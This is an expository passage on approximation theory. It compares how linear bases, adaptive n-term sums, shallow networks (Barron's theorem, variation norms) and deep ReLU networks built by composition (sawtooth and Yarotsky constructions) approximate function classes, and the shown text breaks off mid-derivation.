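# Approximation by composition and by linear combination: when deep networks need fewer parameters than linear bases

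## Building functions by adding and by composing

Approximation theory is the mathematical study of how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones. A computer cannot store an arbitrary continuous function, so it stores a finite list of numbers, called parameters, and a rule for turning them into an approximation. The theory studies how small the error can be for a given number of parameters. For most of the subject's history, the rule was a weighted sum. Polynomials add up powers of x, Fourier series add up sines and cosines, and splines, finite elements and wavelets add up small local pieces. A deep neural network instead composes functions, applying a simple map to the input, then another to the result, and so on through its layers. Since the mid-2010s, much of the mathematical research on neural networks has been about whether composition needs fewer parameters than a weighted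 sum, and for which functions.

### The approximation problem

Start with a target function $f$, typically a real-valued function on the cube $[0,1]^d$, and a norm that measures the size of functions. For each budget $n$ there is a set $\Sigma_n$ of functions that $n$ parameters can describe. The error for the target is the distance to the nearest of them:

$$E_n(f)=\inf_{g\in\Sigma_n}\|f-g\|.$$

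The uniform norm measures the largest gap between a function and its approximant anywhere on the domain, while the $L^2$ norm averages the squared gap and so can be small even when the error is large on a tiny region. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that an approximant can be good on average over the data and still behave poorly in regions where data almost never fall.

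A single target makes a poor test, because any scheme looks perfect on a function that happens to belong to it. The theory therefore takes a whole class $K$ of targets and looks at the worst case:

$$E_n(K)=\sup_{f\in K}E_n(f).$$

In their survey *Neural Network Approximation*, DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) describe the class $K$ as a way to express prior knowledge about the target. For instance, if the target solves a differential equation, a theorem about the smoothness of solutions gives $K$.

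The approximation rate is the exponent $\gamma$ for which $E_n(K)$ falls like $n^{-\gamma}$. Elbrächter and Petersen (2026), in *Compositional Approximation Can Strictly Outperform Superpositional Approximation*, define it as the supremum of all exponents that work, so logarithmic factors don't affect it. The simplest example is a staircase that approximates a function on $[0,1]$ whose slope never exceeds $C$. With steps of length $\varepsilon/C$, the staircase stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target and needs about $C/\varepsilon$ steps, so the rate is 1. On a $d$-dimensional cube, the same construction needs about $(C/\varepsilon)^d$ grid cells, and the rate drops to $1/d$. In ten dimensions, halving the error multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

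### From fixed sums to compositions

In a linear scheme the approximant is

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\varphi_i(x),$$

with basis functions $\varphi_i$ fixed before anyone sees the target. Only the coefficients $c_i$ vary. Splines with evenly spaced knots (piecewise polynomials joined smoothly) are of this kind, as are finite elements on a fixed mesh and the first $n$ terms of a wavelet series, whose terms are shifted and rescaled copies of one short wave. The approximants fill an $n$-dimensional linear space, and the Kolmogorov width of $K$ is the smallest worst-case error that any such space achieves. In $L^2$ the best approximant is an orthogonal projection, so finding it comes down to solving a linear system.

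Best $n$-term approximation keeps the sum but lets the target decide which terms go into it:

$$g(x)=\sum_{k\in\Lambda}c_k\,\varphi_k(x),\qquad |\Lambda|=n.$$

The index set $\Lambda$ specifies which $n$ functions are used from a large dictionary. If the target is a pure tone at the thousandth frequency, a linear scheme that adds frequencies in order from the lowest needs about a thousand terms, while an $n$-term scheme needs one. More generally, Li, Lin and Shen (2022) explain in *Deep learning via dynamical systems* that linear approximation is efficient when the coefficients decay quickly along the fixed order, whereas $n$-term approximation only needs most of them to be negligible, wherever the large ones occur.

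This freedom has to be limited, because if the dictionary had entries arbitrarily close to every function in the space, a single term could approximate any function and the only difficulty would be finding it. Elbrächter and Petersen therefore require the $n$ terms to come from the first $\pi(n)$ entries of the dictionary, where $\pi$ is a polynomial. The approximants then form a union of $n$-dimensional spaces, one for each choice of $n$ entries out of $\pi(n)$.

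A shallow neural network is also a sum, of $W$ units called neurons:

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{W}c_i\,\sigma(b_i+w_i\cdot x)+c_0.$$

Here the activation function $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function of one variable, usually the ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(0,t)$, which makes each unit flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloping on the other. The inner weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ are free, as are the outer coefficients $c_i$, so the functions being added can change too. *Nonlinear Approximation via Compositions* (Shen, Yang and Zhang, 2019) therefore treats the shallow network as an $n$-term approximation whose dictionary contains every possible unit.

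In one dimension this buys almost nothing over splines with movable knots. DeVore and colleagues show that $W$ ReLU units produce every continuous piecewise linear function with $W$ pieces, and never more than $W+1$ pieces. The hat function of the finite element method, which climbs from 0 to 1 on $[0,\tfrac12]$ and returns to 0 at 1, is just

$$h(x)=2\sigma(x)-4\sigma(x-\tfrac12)+2\sigma(x-1).$$

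In two or more dimensions the match fails. Each unit's crease is an entire hyperplane, so a shallow ReLU network that is zero outside a bounded region must be zero everywhere, and cannot equal a localised bump. Applying one more ReLU to a sum of two hats gives such a bump in the plane: $\sigma(h(x)+h(y)-1)$. Neither hat exceeds 1, so their sum exceeds 1 only where both are positive, inside the unit square.

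A deep ReLU network repeats this step as often as the designer likes:

$$z_0=x,\qquad z_\ell=\sigma\bigl(T_\ell(z_{\ell-1})\bigr)\ \text{ for }1\le\ell<L,\qquad g(x)=T_L(z_{L-1}),$$

where each $T_\ell(z)=A_\ell z+b_\ell$ is an affine map and $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. The depth of the network is $L$, the number of affine maps $T_\ell$, which is one more than the number of hidden layers. Its width $W$ is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. The bump in the plane has depth three and width six, and a shallow network has depth two. Conventions differ here, and the difference causes real confusion when people compare theorems. DeVore and colleagues count hidden layers only, and so do Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*; a depth taken from either survey needs one added to it. With $d$ inputs, one output and every hidden layer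 of width $W$, the number of parameters is

$$(d+1)W+W(W+1)(L-2)+(W+1).$$

For a deep network this grows in proportion to the depth but to the square of the width.

Last comes the residual network, the form behind most modern image models and the transformers in large language models. Each layer leaves its input in place and adds a correction, so the layer is the map $x\mapsto x+f(x)$ and the whole network runs

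$$x_{k+1}=x_k+f_k(x_k),\qquad f_k\in\mathcal F.$$

The control family $\mathcal F$ is the set of corrections that one layer can make. When the corrections are small, the recursion is Euler's method for a differential equation, with time corresponding to depth. The network then approximates a flow map, which sends each starting point to the solution's position after a given time.

Li and colleagues place nearly all of these schemes in a single form, $g\circ\varphi$, where $\varphi$ turns the input into a list of features and $g$ is a simple final map. In a linear scheme the features are fixed. In $n$-term approximation they are chosen from a list to fit the target, and in a shallow network they are also tuned continuously. In a deep network $\varphi$ is itself a chain of simple maps, which can be lengthened without adding features. Classical methods also use some composition, since a wavelet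 $\psi((x-x_0)/\lambda)$ composes a template with a shift and a rescaling, but the inner map is always a single affine one.

Deep networks also use sums. Every $A_\ell x$ is a list of weighted sums, the output layer is a linear combination of features, as in a linear scheme, and the correction in a residual layer is often a small shallow network. The two approaches differ mainly in where the complexity comes from as the budget grows. DeVore and colleagues describe joining networks side by side, which produces sums and adds their widths, and end to end, which produces compositions and adds their numbers of hidden layers. A network can therefore reproduce a classical sum. According to Elbrächter and Petersen, most positive results about networks rely on this ability, so the rates they obtain only match those of the older methods.

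### Density and rate

The best-known theorems about neural networks, called universal approximation theorems, establish density, meaning that $E_n(f)\to0$ for every $f$ in the space, but they do not give a rate. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that shallow networks with a continuous sigmoidal activation (one that rises from 0 at minus infinity to 1 at plus infinity) come as close as desired to any continuous function on the cube. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved that all continuous activations except polynomials have this property.

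Cybenko's argument, which Mukherjee and Talukdar reproduce, makes it plain why no speed comes out. Suppose the networks missed some continuous function. Two standard theorems of functional analysis would then supply a nonzero signed measure $\mu$ with

$$\int\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\,d\mu(x)=0\quad\text{for all }w\text{ and }b.$$

Cybenko shows that only the zero measure satisfies this, which is a contradiction. The proof never counts a neuron.

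Lack of density can still rule a scheme out. If the activation is a polynomial of degree $m$, every shallow network is a polynomial of degree at most $m$, however wide it is. Flow maps on the real line are increasing, so they cannot approximate a decreasing function, although Li and colleagues proved density in $L^p$ in dimensions two and up, under mild conditions on $\mathcal F$. Density does not rank the schemes that have it. Polynomials, splines and wavelets are all dense, which is why DeVore and colleagues call universality "not at all special".

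A pair of classical theorems shows what is missing. Weierstrass proved that polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on an interval. Jackson's theorem bounds the error of the best polynomial of degree $n$, for a target with $\alpha$ continuous derivatives, by a constant times

$$\|f^{(\alpha)}\|\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

This identifies smooth functions as easy targets and measures how easy each one is by the size of its derivative. In *Deep Learning and the Rate of Approximation by Flows*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the comparison and ask what replaces smoothness when the approximants are compositions.

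### Closed under addition, closed under composition

Smoothness norms suit linear schemes for an algebraic reason. The sum of two functions in a linear space lies in the same space, so errors obey

$$E_n(f+g)\le E_n(f)+E_n(g).$$

If a fixed linear basis approximates two functions well, it also approximates their sum well. For best $n$-term approximation, this holds only in a weaker form, because the sum of two $n$-term functions can have $2n$ terms. Similarly, the sum of two networks of the same width and depth may need a network twice as wide.

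The flow maps that a control family $\mathcal F$ generates, by contrast, are closed under composition, because running one flow after another gives a flow whose time is the sum of the two. Sums and differences of these maps generally fall outside the set. Cheng and colleagues give the example of the identity map, which a flow produces in zero time. Subtracting the identity from itself gives the zero function, which in one dimension is hard to approximate with a flow.

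A short calculation shows how hard. Suppose every vector field in $\mathcal F$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda$. Two points that start a distance 1 apart are then still at least $e^{-\Lambda T}$ apart at time $T$. A flow map that stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero on $[0,1]$ must bring them within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so

$$T\ge\frac{1}{\Lambda}\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon},$$

and the required time grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A linear scheme gets the zero function for free by setting every coefficient to zero. So a target can be trivial for one kind of scheme and expensive for the other, with no difference in smoothness to explain it.

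### Parameters, bits, and depth or time

The number of parameters alone is not an adequate measure for comparing approximation schemes. For any compact class $K$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, every function in $K$ is within $\varepsilon$ of one of finitely many functions. DeVore and colleagues observe that a single curve can pass through all of these functions, so one real parameter giving the position along the curve is enough to approximate the whole class to within $\varepsilon$. Such a scheme is useless in practice because the slightest change in the parameter can produce an entirely different function.

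Counting bits closes the loophole, since using one parameter to specify one function among very many takes many digits. Elbrächter and Petersen constrain their networks so that $M$ nonzero weights can be stored in $M$ bits, up to logarithmic factors. They do this by letting the size of the weights grow only polynomially in $M$ and the depth only like a power of $\log M$. The remaining unit is depth, or time in the case of flows, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence, regardless of how much each step does.

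Whether extra layers improve the approximation rate can depend on how network size is measured. For Hölder functions of order $\alpha$, meaning those with $|f(x)-f(y)|\le\nu|x-y|^\alpha$, Shen and colleagues proved in 2019 that a ReLU network of depth four and width $N$ reaches an error of order $N^{-2\alpha/d}$. The rate they cite for depth two is $N^{-\alpha/d}$, so two extra layers double the exponent when size is measured by width. But the deeper network has on the order of $N^2$ parameters and the shallow one on the order of $N$, so both rates are $n^{-\alpha/d}$ in terms of the parameter count $n$. Networks whose depth grows with $n$ do achieve a better exponent in $n$, but they are less stable and require more bits. Shen and colleagues also compare running times. They calculate that on a machine with more than $N$ processor cores, which can compute all the neurons of a layer at once,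 a wide network with a few layers is more efficient for these functions than a narrow, very deep one.

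## What linear bases can and cannot approximate cheaply

### Derivatives as the measure of difficulty

Jackson's theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so polynomials might still approximate some rough functions quickly. A converse theorem by Sergei Bernstein shows that they cannot. *How different is rational approximation from piecewise polynomial approximation?* (Huybrechs, 2026) traces the subject back to early twentieth-century work by Bernstein and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin on a single function, $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$. Henri Lebesgue had shown that if polynomials can approximate $|x|$, they can approximate every continuous function. But because $|x|$ has a corner at zero, even the best polynomial of degree $n$ has an error of order $1/n$.

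The converse is easiest to see for periodic functions, with trigonometric polynomials (sums of sines and cosines up to frequency $n$) in place of ordinary ones. It rests on Bernstein's inequality

$$\|T'\|\le n\,\|T\|,$$

which holds for every trigonometric polynomial $T$ of degree $n$: a sum of low frequencies can only be steep if it is also large. Suppose that the best approximants $T_n$ to some $f$ have error at most $n^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, and write

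$$f=T_1+\sum_{j\ge0}\bigl(T_{2^{j+1}}-T_{2^j}\bigr).$$

Both polynomials in the $j$-th difference lie within $2^{-j\alpha}$ of $f$, so the difference has size at most $2\cdot2^{-j\alpha}$. Its degree is at most $2^{j+1}$, so by the inequality its slope is at most $4\cdot2^{j(1-\alpha)}$. If $\alpha>1$, these bounds have a finite sum, so $f$ has a continuous derivative. Repeating the step gives $r$ continuous derivatives whenever $\alpha>r$.

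For fractional $\alpha$, the two theorems together show that the error falls like $n^{-\alpha}$ if and only if $f$ has $\alpha$ derivatives, with the fractional part counted as a Hölder exponent. A norm of derivatives measures difficulty so well for these schemes because it identifies exactly the functions with a given rate. For ordinary polynomials on an interval, this equivalence needs a correction near the endpoints. For example, $\sqrt x$ on $[0,1]$ has infinite slope at zero, but the substitution $x=t^2$ turns it into $|t|$ on $[-1,1]$, so its error also falls like $1/n$, faster than its Hölder exponent of one half suggests. Converse theorems also exist for splines and several nonlinear methods. For networks, DeVore and colleagues knew of them in 2020 only for shallow networks in one variable.

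### The price of many variables

The standard test class in $d$ variables is the Sobolev class $H^r$, which contains the functions on the cube whose derivatives up to order $r$ are square-integrable, with a norm of at most 1. Polynomials of degree less than $n$ in each variable have $N=n^d$ coefficients. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give their worst-case $L^2$ error on this class as

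$$n^{-r}=N^{-r/d}$$

up to constants, with matching upper and lower bounds. Finite elements have the same rate if their degree is high enough. On a cell of width $h$, a local polynomial of degree $r-1$ misses the target by about $h^r$, and a mesh of such cells needs about $h^{-d}$ coefficients. The usual continuous piecewise linear elements reach $N^{-2/d}$ for $r=2$. They stay there even for much smoother targets, because a linear piece cannot follow curvature.

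Take $r=2$, $d=10$ and a target error of 0.01, and ignore the constants. Then

$$N^{-2/10}=0.01\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N=100^5=10^{10}.$$

These ten billion coefficients fill 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and halving the error multiplies their number by 32. The original accuracy takes ten coefficients in one variable and a thousand in three. Numerical analysts call this growth with the number of variables the curse of dimensionality.

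A linear scheme can avoid the curse of dimensionality if the target class is small enough. Sparse grids, the standard example, use products of one-dimensional hat functions and leave out those that are narrow in many directions at once. For targets with up to two derivatives in each variable, including all the mixed ones, the error is at most of order $N^{-2}(\log N)^{3(d-1)}$. But such a target has mixed derivatives up to order $2d$. Mao and Xu compare the classes by their metric entropy, the smallest worst-case error achievable when $m$ bits describe each function. By this measure, the sparse-grid class is about as small as the Sobolev class with $r=2d$, on which ordinary polynomials also reach $N^{-2}$. The logarithmic factors can also be large. For a related method that selects frequencies in a Fourier series, the number of terms includes a factor of $(\log n)^{d-1}$, which is already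 about 930,000 for $d=10$ and $n=100$.

### A bound on every fixed basis at once

Perhaps some basis that nobody has thought of would do better than polynomials or finite elements on $H^r$. The Kolmogorov width answers this by taking the best case over all of them:

$$d_n(K)=\inf_{\dim Y=n}\ \sup_{f\in K}\ \inf_{g\in Y}\|f-g\|.$$

The span of any $n$ basis functions is one of the spaces $Y$ in the infimum, so every linear scheme has a worst-case error of at least $d_n(K)$, however it computes the coefficients.

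The parity functions show how large this bound can be. Let the domain be the $2^d$ strings of $d$ bits, all equally likely, and for each subset $S$ of the positions let

$$\chi_S(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}x_i}.$$

The parity $\chi_S$ is $+1$ if the string has an even number of ones at the positions in $S$ and $-1$ if the number is odd. There are $2^d$ of these functions, and each has norm 1. If $S$ and $T$ differ, some position $i$ lies in exactly one of them, and flipping bit $i$ changes the sign of $\chi_S\chi_T$. Pairing each string with its flipped copy shows that the average of $\chi_S\chi_T$ is zero, so the parities are orthonormal.

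Now take any $n$-dimensional space $Y$ with orthonormal basis $e_1,\dots,e_n$, and let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto it. Since the parities form an orthonormal basis of all functions on the $2^d$ strings,

$$\sum_S\|P\chi_S\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^n\sum_S\langle e_j,\chi_S\rangle^2=\sum_{j=1}^n\|e_j\|^2=n.$$

The average of $\|P\chi_S\|^2$ over the $2^d$ parities is $n/2^d$, so at least one parity has a value no larger than that. Its squared distance from $Y$ is

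$$1-\|P\chi_S\|^2\ge1-\frac{n}{2^d}.$$

Averaged over all parities of $d$ bits, the squared error of the best approximation from a space spanned by $n$ basis functions is exactly $1-n/2^d$, so a space that does well on a few parities does worse on the rest. With 30 bits and a million basis functions, the average is more than 0.999, while the zero function has squared error 1.

Each parity, however, needs only a small network. Its value depends only on the count $s=\sum_{i\in S}x_i$, and a zigzag of straight pieces passes through the required values at $s=0,1,\dots,|S|$:

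$$\chi_S(x)=1-2\sigma(s)+4\sum_{j=1}^{|S|-1}(-1)^{j+1}\sigma(s-j).$$

This is a shallow ReLU network with at most $d$ neurons. For 30 bits it has at most 961 parameters, and the inner weights specify which bits to count.

The same counting argument applies to any class that contains many orthogonal functions. If $K$ contains $2n$ of them, each of norm $a$, then $d_n(K)\ge a/\sqrt2$. For $H^r$, we can divide the cube into $2n$ cells of side $h\approx(2n)^{-1/d}$ and put one smooth bump in each. Each derivative multiplies the size of a bump by about $1/h$, so a bump in the class can have norm of order $h^r$. Therefore $d_n(H^r)$ is at least of order $n^{-r/d}$, and no fixed basis can reduce the error of polynomials by more than a constant factor.

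### Letting the target choose the terms

The simplest way to adapt a sum to its target is to move the knots of a piecewise polynomial, the points where its pieces meet. When a staircase with $n$ steps of equal width approximates $\sqrt x$ on $[0,1]$, its largest error is on the first step, where the function climbs by $n^{-1/2}$. At the best step height, the error is half the climb, so an error of 0.01 takes 2,500 steps. With knots at $(k/n)^2$ instead, the function climbs by $1/n$ on every step, and 50 steps are enough.

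Fifty steps are also enough for any other continuous function that increases from 0 to 1, if the knots are again placed at equal rises. With movable knots, the number of steps needed depends on the total rise and fall, $\int|f'|$, rather than on the largest slope. No fixed set of knots works for all these functions, because the steep part can be anywhere.

If the location of the singularity is known, a fixed mesh that becomes finer towards it is enough, and the scheme stays linear. Huybrechs reviews how accurate this can be for $x^\alpha$. The nodes are at $1,\eta,\eta^2,\dots$ for some $\eta<1$, with a polynomial of degree $m$ on each of $m$ intervals. Every interval is equally far from the singularity relative to its length, so the polynomials converge at the same geometric rate on all of them. About $n=m^2$ coefficients then give an error of order $e^{-c\sqrt n}$.

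Besov classes make the general gain precise. The class $B^s(L_\tau)$ contains functions with $s$ derivatives, where $s$ may be fractional and the derivatives are measured in $L_\tau$. (A third index makes finer distinctions that do not affect the exponents here.) A small $\tau$ tolerates large derivatives on small regions. In terms of the coefficients $a_k$ of an orthonormal wavelet basis, the condition becomes particularly simple when $1/\tau=s/d+1/2$, namely $\sum|a_k|^\tau\le1$ up to constants. The $k$-th largest coefficient is then at most $k^{-1/\tau}$, since $k$ coefficients are at least that large. Keeping the $n$ largest therefore leaves a squared error of at most

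$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-2/\tau}\lesssim n^{1-2/\tau},$$

and so an error of order $n^{-s/d}$. With slightly more smoothness, all the coefficients worth keeping lie among the first $\pi(n)$ for some polynomial $\pi$, so the search for them is finite.

A fixed basis does much worse on these classes when $\tau<2$. A bump of width $h$ in $B^s(L_\tau)$ can have an $L^2$ norm of order $h^{s-d/\tau+d/2}$, so by the counting argument the Kolmogorov width is at least of order

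$$n^{-\left(\frac sd-\frac1\tau+\frac12\right)}.$$

For functions on a square with two derivatives in $L_1$, the error of the best $n$-term approximation falls as $n^{-1}$, while the error with a fixed basis falls no faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes about 100 wavelets if they are chosen to suit the function, and about 10,000 functions from a fixed basis. If the derivatives are in $L_2$ instead ($\tau=2$), choosing the terms does not improve the rate.

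Adaptive finite element methods achieve the same gain by computing an approximation, estimating the error in each cell and splitting the cells where it is largest. Li and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Embeddings Between Quasi-Banach Besov Spaces and Shallow ReLU Variation Spaces*, explain that Besov classes with $\tau<1$ are natural here because they describe solutions of differential equations that are smooth except at corners and edges.

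The exponent $s/d$ still contains the dimension, so the ten-variable example needs about $10^{10}$ terms with or without adaptation. DeVore and colleagues report that no method whose parameters depend continuously on the target beats the rate $n^{-s/d}$ on these classes, and the deep networks that do beat it lack this continuity. After choosing its terms or cells, an adaptive method also still only adds their contributions and never applies one to the output of another.

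### Barron's theorem

Neurons form a much richer dictionary than wavelets, since each can point in any direction. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a class for which they remove the dimension from the exponent. Write the target as a combination of waves, $f(x)=\int e^{i\omega\cdot x}\hat f(\omega)\,d\omega$, and let

$$C_f=\int|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

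This is the original Barron norm. It adds up the amplitudes of the waves, each weighted by its frequency. Barron proved that for every $n$ there is a shallow network $f_n$ with $n$ sigmoidal units such that, in $L^2$ with respect to any probability measure on a ball of radius $r$,

$$\|f-f_n\|\le\frac{2rC_f}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof first writes $f$ as a mixture of steps. A wave of frequency $\omega$ varies only along the direction of $\omega$, and its total rise and fall across the ball is at most $2r|\omega|$. It can be reproduced by many small steps in that direction, whose heights add up to this total. Adding the waves that make up $f$ therefore gives $f$, apart from a constant, as a mixture of steps with total height at most $V=2rC_f$. A sigmoidal unit with large inner weights is almost a step.

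The rest is a sampling argument by Bernard Maurey, which Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, set out in full. Suppose that $f=\sum a_ih_i$ with $\sum|a_i|=V$ and every $\|h_i\|\le1$. Pick a random term $Y$ that equals $V\,\mathrm{sign}(a_i)\,h_i$ with probability $|a_i|/V$. The mean of $Y$ is $f$, so the average of $n$ independent draws has expected squared error

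$$\frac{E\|Y\|^2-\|f\|^2}{n}\le\frac{V^2}{n}.$$

At least one outcome must have error no larger than the average, and it is a sum of only $n$ units. The sampling probabilities depend on $f$, so the argument does not apply to a fixed basis.

Barron also proved that every fixed basis of $n$ functions has a worst-case error of at least order $Cn^{-1/d}$ on the class $C_f\le C$. The proof again uses a large set of orthogonal functions. On the unit cube, the waves $\cos(2\pi k\cdot x)$ are orthogonal if $k$ ranges over integer vectors of length at most $R$, with only one taken from each pair $\pm k$. There are about $R^d$ of these waves, up to a constant that depends on $d$. Multiplying each by a factor of order $C/R$ puts it in the class. Choosing $R$ of order $n^{1/d}$ then gives $2n$ orthogonal functions of norm about $Cn^{-1/d}$, which implies the bound. In ten dimensions, with constants ignored,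 an error of 0.01 requires $10^4$ neurons, with about 120,000 parameters, or $10^{20}$ fixed basis functions. In two dimensions both error bounds shrink at the same rate in $n$, so the network's advantage starts at $d=3$.

The bound can still depend strongly on dimension, because $C_f$ may grow exponentially with $d$. For the Gaussian $e^{-|x|^2/2}$ it is at most $\sqrt d$, and Barron lists many other functions with moderate values, but smoothness alone does not guarantee a moderate $C_f$. Finding the units is also a problem in practice. Barron showed that it is enough to add them one at a time, but knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find accurate networks in time polynomial in $d$.

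### The sharp exponent

Barron left open the exact rate in each dimension. For powers of the ReLU, $\sigma_k(t)=\max(0,t)^k$, Siegel and Xu settled it in 2021 on a class defined by the neurons themselves. They consider functions of the form

$$f(x)=\int\sigma_k(\omega\cdot x+b)\,d\mu(\omega,b),\qquad|\omega|=1,$$

where $\mu$ is a signed measure that distributes weight over all possible neurons. The variation norm of $f$ is the smallest total weight that works. For $k=1$ many authors call this the Barron norm too, although it is weaker than its Fourier counterpart and admits more functions. On functions with variation norm at most 1, the best $L^2$ error of a sum of $n$ neurons, with the total size of the outer coefficients bounded, is of order

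$$n^{-\frac12-\frac{2k+1}{2d}},$$

and the Kolmogorov width is of order $n^{-(2k+1)/(2d)}$. For ReLU units in ten dimensions the exponents are 0.65 and 0.15. An error of 0.01 then takes about 1,200 neurons or $2\times10^{13}$ fixed basis functions, again without constants. Mao and Xu now quote the upper bound for the uniform norm as well.

The proof shows where each part of the exponent comes from. Neurons with similar directions and offsets are similar functions. Shifting a step by $\delta$ changes it only on a strip of width $\delta$, so its $L^2$ norm changes by about $\delta^{1/2}$, and each power of the ReLU adds one order of smoothness. The neurons form a $d$-dimensional family, so $n$ of them can be spaced about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. Interpolating between these fixed neurons reproduces all the others with an error of order

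$$(n^{-1/d})^{k+1/2}=n^{-(2k+1)/(2d)}.$$

The interpolation step is a linear scheme, and by the width bound no linear scheme has a better exponent. Applying Maurey's sampling to the interpolation residual multiplies the error by another $n^{-1/2}$. The extra $1/2$ in the exponent therefore comes entirely from choosing the neurons based on the target function.

Mao and Xu object that rates of this kind come more from the small size of the target classes than from the networks. They fix the inner weights in advance, spread evenly over all directions and offsets, and solve only for the $N$ outer coefficients. On the Sobolev class with $r=(d+2k+1)/2$ derivatives, this linear scheme has the same exponent, $1/2+(2k+1)/(2d)$, which equals $r/d$. Barron's class also overlaps with classical smoothness classes. In ten dimensions, any function with seven square-integrable derivatives has finite $C_f$,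 and polynomials already approximate such functions at the rate $N^{-0.7}$.

The objection holds for these smooth functions but not for the whole variation class. The metric entropy of the variation class falls at the same rate as that of the Sobolev class with $(d+2k+1)/2$ derivatives, so describing functions to a given accuracy takes the same order of bits in either class. Yet the error of every fixed basis is larger on the variation class by a factor of order $n^{1/2}$. For example, the $k$-th derivative of a single neuron $\sigma_k(\omega\cdot x+b)$ jumps across a hyperplane, so the neuron has fewer than $k+\tfrac12$ derivatives in $L^2$ in any dimension, far short of what the Sobolev class requires. An adapted sum represents this neuron exactly with one term, while a fixed basis must use the same terms to approximate neurons for every possible hyperplane.

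Li and Wang connect this class to adaptive finite elements. They prove that for $\tau<1$, Besov functions with more than $k+d/\tau$ derivatives have finite variation norm, and that this threshold cannot be lowered. One of their examples is the equation $-\Delta u=1$ on a square with $u=0$ on the boundary, whose solution has a mild singularity at each corner. Shallow ReLU networks approximate the solution in $L^2$ at the rate $n^{-5/4}$, compared with $N^{-1}$ for piecewise linear elements on a uniform mesh. The network's rate is easy to match in two dimensions, though, since quadratic elements achieve close to $N^{-3/2}$.

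All the networks in these theorems have a single hidden layer, so none of these gains comes from depth. Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks*, argue that deep networks should be compared with approximation by movable knots and $n$-term sums. If a well-chosen sum achieves the same improvement over a fixed basis as a deep network, that improvement is not evidence that depth helps.

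## How repeated composition multiplies detail

### Stretching and folding

The simplest function that depth makes cheap, even compared with a spline whose knots can move, is a zigzag. It starts from the hat function $h$, which needs only two ReLU units on $[0,1]$:

$$h(x)=2\sigma(x)-4\sigma(x-\tfrac12).$$

The function $h$, called the tent map, stretches $[0,1]$ to twice its length and folds it in the middle, so it maps each half onto the whole interval.

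The function $h_k$ applies $h$ to its input $k$ times in a row. In $h_2(x)=h(h(x))$, the inner value $h(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$, so the graph of $h_2$ forms a full tent over that interval. As $x$ goes from $\tfrac12$ to 1, the inner value falls back to 0 and the graph repeats the tent in reverse. The result has two teeth and four linear pieces. Similarly, since $h_{k+1}(x)=h_k(h(x))$, the graph of $h_{k+1}$ consists of two half-width copies of the graph of $h_k$, the second reversed. Each composition therefore doubles the number of pieces, and $h_k$ has $2^k$ of them, with slopes $\pm2^k$. It equals 0 at the even multiples of $2^{-k}$ and 1 at the odd ones. For example, $h$ sends $\tfrac18$ to $\tfrac14$, then to $\tfrac12$, then to 1, so $h_3(\tfrac18)=1$.

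Each copy of $h$ takes one hidden layer of two neurons. A network of width 2 and depth $k+1$ has

$$4+6(k-1)+3=6k+1$$

parameters. A linear spline with $n$ pieces and free knots stores $2n$ numbers, namely $n-1$ interior knots and $n+1$ heights. For $k=20$ the sawtooth has 1,048,576 pieces, which take 121 parameters as a network and about 2.1 million numbers as a spline. Adding two functions with $n$ pieces each gives at most $2n-1$ pieces, whereas composing them can give $n^2$.

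Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) brought the sawtooth into network theory to prove that shallower networks need far more neurons. He described it as a piecewise linear counterpart of a Fourier basis, much as the parities are the Fourier basis on strings of bits. Daubechies and colleagues (2019) made this more concrete. Triangle waves of all frequencies, in a sine and a cosine version, form a basis for the square-integrable functions with mean zero. A triangle wave of frequency 1,000 needs only 11 hidden layers of width 2, because the number of layers grows like the logarithm of the frequency. A network of fixed width can therefore produce any sum of $n$ such waves, with frequencies up to $\lambda$, from about $n\log\lambda$ parameters.

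The doubling depends on the height of the tent. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) considers the lower tent $ah$ with $a\le\tfrac12$. Its values never pass the fold at $\tfrac12$, so every later copy uses only its rising half, and $k$ copies give

$$a(2a)^{k-1}h(x),$$

which has two pieces however large $k$ is. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) connects this sensitivity to fixed points, where the graph of the map crosses the line $y=x$. The low tent meets that line only at zero or along its rising half, while a tent with $a>\tfrac12$ crosses it again on the falling half.

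### A parabola made of sawtooths

Few applications call for a sawtooth, but Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, used sawtooths to build $x^2$, and from it the multiplication that ReLU networks lack. Let $f_m$ be the piecewise linear function that agrees with $x^2$ at the multiples of $2^{-m}$. Between two neighbouring nodes $a$ and $b$, the chord lies above the parabola by

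$$(x-a)(b-x)\le\frac{(b-a)^2}{4}.$$

Since $b-a=2^{-m}$, the largest error of $f_m$ on $[0,1]$ is $2^{-2m-2}$.

Now compare $f_m$ with $f_{m-1}$, whose cells are twice as wide. The two agree at the old nodes. At the midpoint of each old cell, $f_{m-1}$ is too high by $(2^{-(m-1)})^2/4=4^{-m}$, and $f_m$ removes exactly this error. The correction is the same in every cell because $x^2$ has constant curvature. So $f_{m-1}-f_m$ is 0 at the old nodes, $4^{-m}$ at the new ones and linear in between, which makes it $4^{-m}h_m$. Starting from $f_0(x)=x$,

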